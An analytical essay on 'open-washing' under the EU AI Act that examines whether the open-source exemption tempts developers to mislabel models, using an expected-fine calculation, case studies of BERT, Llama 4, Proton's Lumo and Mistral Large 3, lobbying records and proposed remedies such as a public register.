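A developer that publishes its weights under a suitable licence avoids some of the AI Act's duties, even if it says almost nothing about how it trained the model. Critics conclude that the Act gives companies a reason to call their models open source. Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI* argues that this incentive exists because the Act offers exemptions for open source without clearly defining it. The argument is plausible, but some of its assumptions are doubtful.

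### Open-washing, partial openness and loose usage

Open-washing means calling a model open or open source to gain the benefits of the label without releasing what the label implies. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse compare it to what happened to fair-trade coffee, which began as a movement to get farmers better terms. Within a decade, Starbucks and Nestlé were using the fair-trade label in their marketing, and its standards had weakened. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that AI companies take credit for openness while withholding training details that would expose them to scientific criticism and lawsuits.

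A developer that releases only some parts of a model isn't open-washing if it says clearly what is missing. The Soofi S team withheld a newspaper archive but described it and stated what share of the training data it made up, so readers of the paper would not have expected to find it in the download.

Many people who gain nothing from the label also say "open source" when they mean "open weight". Even careful developers change their terms. According to DataEthics.eu, Ai2 marketed Olmo as open source, then as open weight, and then as a "fully open language model". "Open weight" undersold Olmo, which came with its data and code. Other wrong labels are mistakes, because computer scientists find it hard to license their work correctly on GitHub, as *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) points out.

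Outsiders can rarely see a company's intentions, but they can check whether the parts missing from a release matter to the people who rely on the label, and whether the company corrects its wording when someone complains.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that legal relief encourages open-washing has four premises:

1. Calling a model open source brings legal relief.
2. The relief is valuable to the developer.
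3. The label costs less than real disclosure.
4. Regulators seldom catch false claims.

If all four are true, a company that wants to save money will use the label and disclose as little as possible. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse made this argument in early 2024 based on a draft of the Act, and predicted that open-source status would become "highly attractive" to any provider.

A company can also take advantage of the exemption without lying. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the word "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It gives the example of Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. An AI developer could similarly meet every condition of the open source exemption while contributing very little, by publishing a model that hardly anyone can afford to run or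 by leaving out the safety classifiers that a business would need to use it.

### When a false claim pays

Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €100 million releases a model with 70 billion parameters. Its licence requires very large companies to ask for permission, so the model doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the company claims it anyway. Assume the duties it avoids would have cost €150,000 for technical documentation, €50,000 for information to customers and €100,000 for a representative in the EU over three years. The saving, *S*, is €300,000.

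If the Commission catches the company, the company has to pay for these duties after all and may also have to pay a fine, *F*. If the chance of being caught is *p*, a false claim costs less on average than compliance when

*p* × (*S* + *F*) < *S*

With a 5% chance of detection, the result depends on the fine:

| What the Commission does if it catches the company | Average cost of a false claim | Cost of complying |
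|---|---|---|
| Makes it comply, with no fine | €15,000 | €300,000 |
| Makes it comply and fines it €2 million | €115,000 | €300,000 |
| Makes it comply and fines it €15 million, the maximum for a company of this size | €765,000 | €300,000 |

With a €2 million fine, the false open-source claim becomes unprofitable on average once the chance of detection exceeds 13%. With the maximum fine, the threshold is about 2%. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €3 billion, so even a 0.1% chance of that fine would cost it €3 million on average, ten times the assumed saving.

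The company could also get the relief honestly by deleting the clause about large companies. If it expects a 5% chance of being caught and fined €2 million, it does better to make the false claim only if keeping the clause is worth more than €115,000 to it.

These figures are invented and leave out damage to the company's reputation, but they show that the likely fine matters more than the maximum in the law. The Commission says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, so a company that corrects its licence when asked might never pay a fine. That is fair to a developer that made a mistake, but it also reduces the financial risk of deliberately making a false claim.

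### Whether the label brings relief

The first premise is weaker than it looks, because the term "open source" has no legal effect by itself. Meta can't get relief for Llama 4 by calling it open source, because the user threshold in its licence disqualifies the model. A company whose model qualifies keeps its relief even if it advertises the model as "open weight".

The label may still have influenced how officials understood the law before the Commission published its guidelines in 2025. Jordan Maris of the Open Source Initiative, who previously worked for the EU and says he was responsible for creating the exemption, gave an account of this in the forum thread *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*. Lawmakers kept asking him about training data, such as what would happen if a developer found a single copyrighted image in a published dataset. According to Maris, "a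 certain big tech company" already had the answer that open source AI meant open weights, which lawmakers found attractive because it removed their questions about data. His account is the most direct evidence that a company tried to shape the term's legal meaning, although it comes from one person who was promoting a rival definition.

In April 2025, 31 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to rule that such models were not open source under the Act. Their letter, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), names Meta and objects both to its licence restrictions and to companies that withhold code and information about training data. One of its examples seems out of date, since Meta had already dropped its ban on using Llama's outputs to improve other models. The Commission's guidelines later accepted the objection to user thresholds but not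 the one about missing code and data. This made it harder to claim the exemption for a model like Llama 4, but did nothing to discourage companies from publishing weights under a permissive licence while withholding code and information about training data.

### What the relief is worth

The exemption excludes systemic-risk models, so the biggest companies may get no regulatory relief for their most powerful models, though they can still get it for smaller ones.

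Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act encourages "openish" systems because it doesn't define open source precisely, but also finds the exemption "very limited in scope". Such a limited exemption can still influence companies that would gain from the label anyway, but it is unlikely to be their main reason for using it.

Published estimates of compliance costs don't show how much the exemption saves, because they cover much more than the duties it lifts. Yew and colleagues cite costs of up to €400,000, and up to 17% of development costs, but these are for complying with the Act in general. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) covers general-purpose models, but it uses the European Parliament's draft and includes the costs of internal and external evaluations. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the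 EU, says that negotiators later deleted most of the binding duties Parliament had proposed. The remaining documentation probably costs much less than either estimate.

Some companies may value the relief because it helps them protect business secrets, as well as because it saves money. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Only regulators can ask for the technical documentation, but a company that distrusts them might still strongly prefer not to write it.

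### What the lobbying was about

Some organisations lobbied openly for the exemption, which suggests that they wanted it. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* describes a coalition with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, LAION and Open Future. GitHub's chief executive told policymakers in Brussels that the Act should exempt developers, and the coalition warned that the Act might otherwise treat volunteers' projects as commercial products. Several of these organisations had little need to stretch the label, however. EleutherAI, for example, had published the data and code for its Pythia models. GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so the coalition's interests were not purely those of volunteers.

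Corporate Europe Observatory reports that Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha wanted weaker rules for all general-purpose models and persuaded the French and German governments to support them. Weaker rules would have helped closed models as much as open ones.

The largest companies seem to have cared most about copyright. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, based on interviews and confidential lobby papers, describes the negotiations over the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The trade association Business Europe called copyright the "make or break" chapter. A participant from a non-profit said companies had resisted external evaluation, but much less than they resisted the copyright rules. A later draft of the code replaced a duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets with "reasonable efforts" to get information about them.

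The exemption doesn't lift the copyright duty, so a company mainly concerned about copyright would gain little by qualifying. This is evidence against a strong regulatory motive. Meta refused to sign the code in July 2025, citing legal uncertainty, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*. Signatories had to promise, among other things, not to train on pirated material.

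Meta has used open source as a political argument in other disputes. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* describes an open letter that asked the EU for more consistent regulation and focused partly on open source. Meta was the only major AI developer to sign it, and there were hints that it was aimed at data-protection law. The open source label may therefore help Meta argue its case to the EU even if the exemption is of no use to the company.

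### BERT, Llama, Lumo and Mistral Large 3

Google released BERT, an influential language model, in 2018 and called it open source. Liesenfeld (2025), in *BERT*, calls this the "original sin" of open-washing. The paper that introduced BERT named English Wikipedia and a collection of self-published novels as its training data, but Google never said exactly what it had used. Using the novels for AI training broke their publisher's terms, and journalists had questioned Google about the collection as early as 2016.

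The Commission didn't propose the AI Act until 2021, so legal relief can't explain Google's choice of words. BERT was also more open than many models called open source today. The European index ranked it 31st out of 123 systems in August 2026, 55 places above Llama 4.

In *Maybe Meta's Llama claims to be open source*, Willison (2025) finds it credible that Meta insists on the term "open source" partly because of the AI Act, which rewards open source without requiring the Open Source Initiative's definition. Willison is a programmer, not a lawyer, and used an AI model to search the Act. The post now includes a correction from Steve O'Grady, who pointed out that Meta was already stretching the term in 2017, before the AI Act existed, with a custom licence for React, its software for building web pages.

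Meta introduced Llama 2 in July 2023 as "our open source large language model", while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. The timing is consistent with a regulatory motive, but the React licence shows that Meta didn't need one to use the label. When the Open Source Initiative published its AI definition, Meta replied that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions don't fit today's complex models (Axios, *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI*, 2024).

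Meta's reply has some merit on training data, where even supporters of free software disagree, but it doesn't answer the complaint about the licence. The Open Source Initiative says in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that nobody needs the new definition to judge Llama, because the licence fails the old software definition by discriminating against certain users and uses.

Meta's licence terms also make it unlikely that the company was seeking the EU's open-source exemption, because Llama 4's terms bar Europeans from using its multimodal models. That exclusion may itself be a response to regulation, since Yew and colleagues list keeping a product out of the EU market as a separate way to avoid the Act.

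Proton advertised its assistant Lumo as "fully open source, so anyone can verify that it's private and secure". The European Open Source AI Index found only the code for Lumo's web and mobile apps, and compared the claim to calling Windows open source because Microsoft had published the code of one small program, Windows Terminal. A separate review by "is it really FOSS?", titled *Lumo*, also found open licences on the apps but no source code for the service.

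Proton pointed to its privacy policy, which names the open models behind Lumo. The index replied that Proton had still not released the instructions it gives those models or the method it uses to choose which one answers a question. A customer who asked Proton for the code reported that the company said the open-source claim "reflects our long-term intention" (quoted in *Proton markets Lumo as "open source"*).

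Proton had little to gain from the AI Act's open-source exemptions. The exemption for models benefits the companies that provide them, and the exemption for systems doesn't lift the transparency rules for chatbots. Proton sells privacy, so a claim that anyone can check its code is valuable advertising. The claim is also seriously overstated, because people can't inspect the service that handles their questions.

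Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, is the best candidate for a model labelled open source to gain regulatory relief. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records weights under Apache 2.0 but no information about pretraining or fine-tuning data. On release day, the index accused Mistral of open-washing by blurring the difference between open weight and open source. It added that Mistral had recently signed an Open Source Initiative letter in favour of open data. The index has published Proton's reply to its criticism but none from Mistral.

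Mistral Large 3 could well qualify for the exemption if its training compute stayed below the systemic-risk limit. The label "open source" would then be roughly correct under the Commission's guidelines but wrong under the OSAID. Outsiders can't estimate the compute from the index's entry because it doesn't give the number of training tokens.

Mistral had earlier responded to criticism by replacing "open source" with "open weights", according to the European Open Source AI Index. That change would not have reduced its legal relief, because its licences and published files stayed the same. The exemption could help explain why Mistral chooses permissive licences, but not why it would return to calling its models "open source".

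| Product | What outsiders could get | Could the label have been a way to get relief under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | The model and the names of two data sources | No, the Act did not exist |
| Llama 4 | Weights under a restrictive licence | Not since the 2025 guidelines |
| Lumo | Code for the web and mobile apps | Hardly, since Proton built a chatbot on other companies' models |
| Mistral Large 3 | Weights under Apache 2.0 | The release may qualify, whatever Mistral calls it |

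### Other motives and how to tell them apart

A company's reasons for calling a model open source may differ from its reasons for withholding parts of it. Marketing is an obvious reason to use the label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse found that news coverage of Llama 2 and Llama 3 almost always repeated Meta's claim that the models were open source without questioning it. Openness can also attract researchers who want their work to be visible. Yew and colleagues add that outside developers improve a company's technology for free when they build on its models, and that giving a model away can weaken competitors who sell theirs.

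Companies withhold training data because they fear copyright claims and want to protect trade secrets, but these motives don't explain why they call their models open source. A developer with pirated books in its training data has good reason to hide them whether it calls the model open source, open weight or closed. Much of what critics call open-washing may therefore combine a marketing decision about the label with a legal decision to withhold data, and have no connection to the exemption.

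Different motives should leave different traces:

| Motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Legal relief | Companies change their licences to match the guidelines, keep training just below 10²⁵ operations, and claim the exemption when the AI Office asks |
| Marketing | Companies use the same label in countries without an exemption, and for products that it doesn't cover |
| Recruitment and outside contributions | Companies stress openness to job applicants, and release the tools that outside developers need |
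| Fear of copyright claims | Companies publish training code and test results but withhold data |
| Trade secrecy | Companies withhold training code and methods even when the data is lawful to share |
| Habit | Companies used the label before 2021 and don't change it when the rules change |

Marketing and habit explain the cases above better than legal relief does. But these are only four well-known products, and critics chose them because the claims of openness looked bad. Yew and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had little documentation of companies exploiting the Act, which was still new.

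The answers to the AI Office's information requests of August 2026 would be much better evidence, because companies may have had to say whether they rely on the exemption. Those answers are not public. Researchers could meanwhile compare licences from before and after the 2025 guidelines. If many companies removed user thresholds from the licences of models sold in Europe but kept them elsewhere, that would show the exemption influenced them. Removing a threshold would also benefit users, so a regulatory motive isn't always bad.

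### Remedies and their cost to small developers

The third premise, that the label takes less effort than real disclosure, is the strongest, because a company can qualify for relief with a permissive licence and a user guide. Legislators could change this by making relief depend on specific parts of a release. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse want the law to encourage companies to disclose their data. But if legislators required the full dataset, a hospital's model could never qualify. If they accepted a detailed description instead, writing it would be a lot of work for small teams. Maris calls the task "extremely taxing" and says that releasing the data is almost always easier. A short account of training and testing would take a small team much less work.

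Assessors can instead judge each model from published evidence, as the European index does. They then do most of the work, but a small developer still has to answer questions and dispute mistakes. Even experienced reviewers can have trouble deciding what they are assessing, as in the argument over whether Lumo is a model. Self-classification, as in the Linux Foundation tool that Le Hors presents, takes less work for everyone but is easier to abuse.

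A public register would deal more directly with false claims. Anyone can read a model's licence, but a developer doesn't currently have to announce that it is relying on the exemption. The AI Office could require a one-page entry with the licence, the estimated training compute and links to the published files. A small developer could complete it within a day, since it already needs this information to work out whether it qualifies. Competitors and customers could then report doubtful entries. In the worked case above, with a €2 million fine, a register that raised the chance of detection from 5% to 15% would raise the average cost of a false claim to €345,000, more than the cost of complying.

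Legislators could also define "open-weight" and "fully open" as separate legal terms and give more relief for the second. This would add almost no paperwork for developers, and Mistral's earlier change of wording suggests that companies would accept the more modest "open-weight". But small developers that publish everything except data they aren't allowed to share would get the same label as a large company that withholds its data by choice, unless the law accepted a good description of the data as a substitute.

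| Remedy | Main benefit | Cost to a small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Relief tied to named parts | Rewards disclosure beyond the weights | Low for a short account of training, high for detailed data documentation |
| Assessment from evidence | Lets others check each judgment | Time to answer questions and correct mistakes |
| Public register | Exposes false claims | About a day for each model |
| Separate legal terms | Makes labels more accurate | Little paperwork, but possible loss of relief if it can't share its data |

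The register would be the easiest to introduce, but it would catch only developers that don't meet the conditions. A company that publishes its weights under Apache 2.0 and says nothing about its training data could file a truthful entry. To change that company's behaviour, legislators would have to set stricter conditions for the relief.
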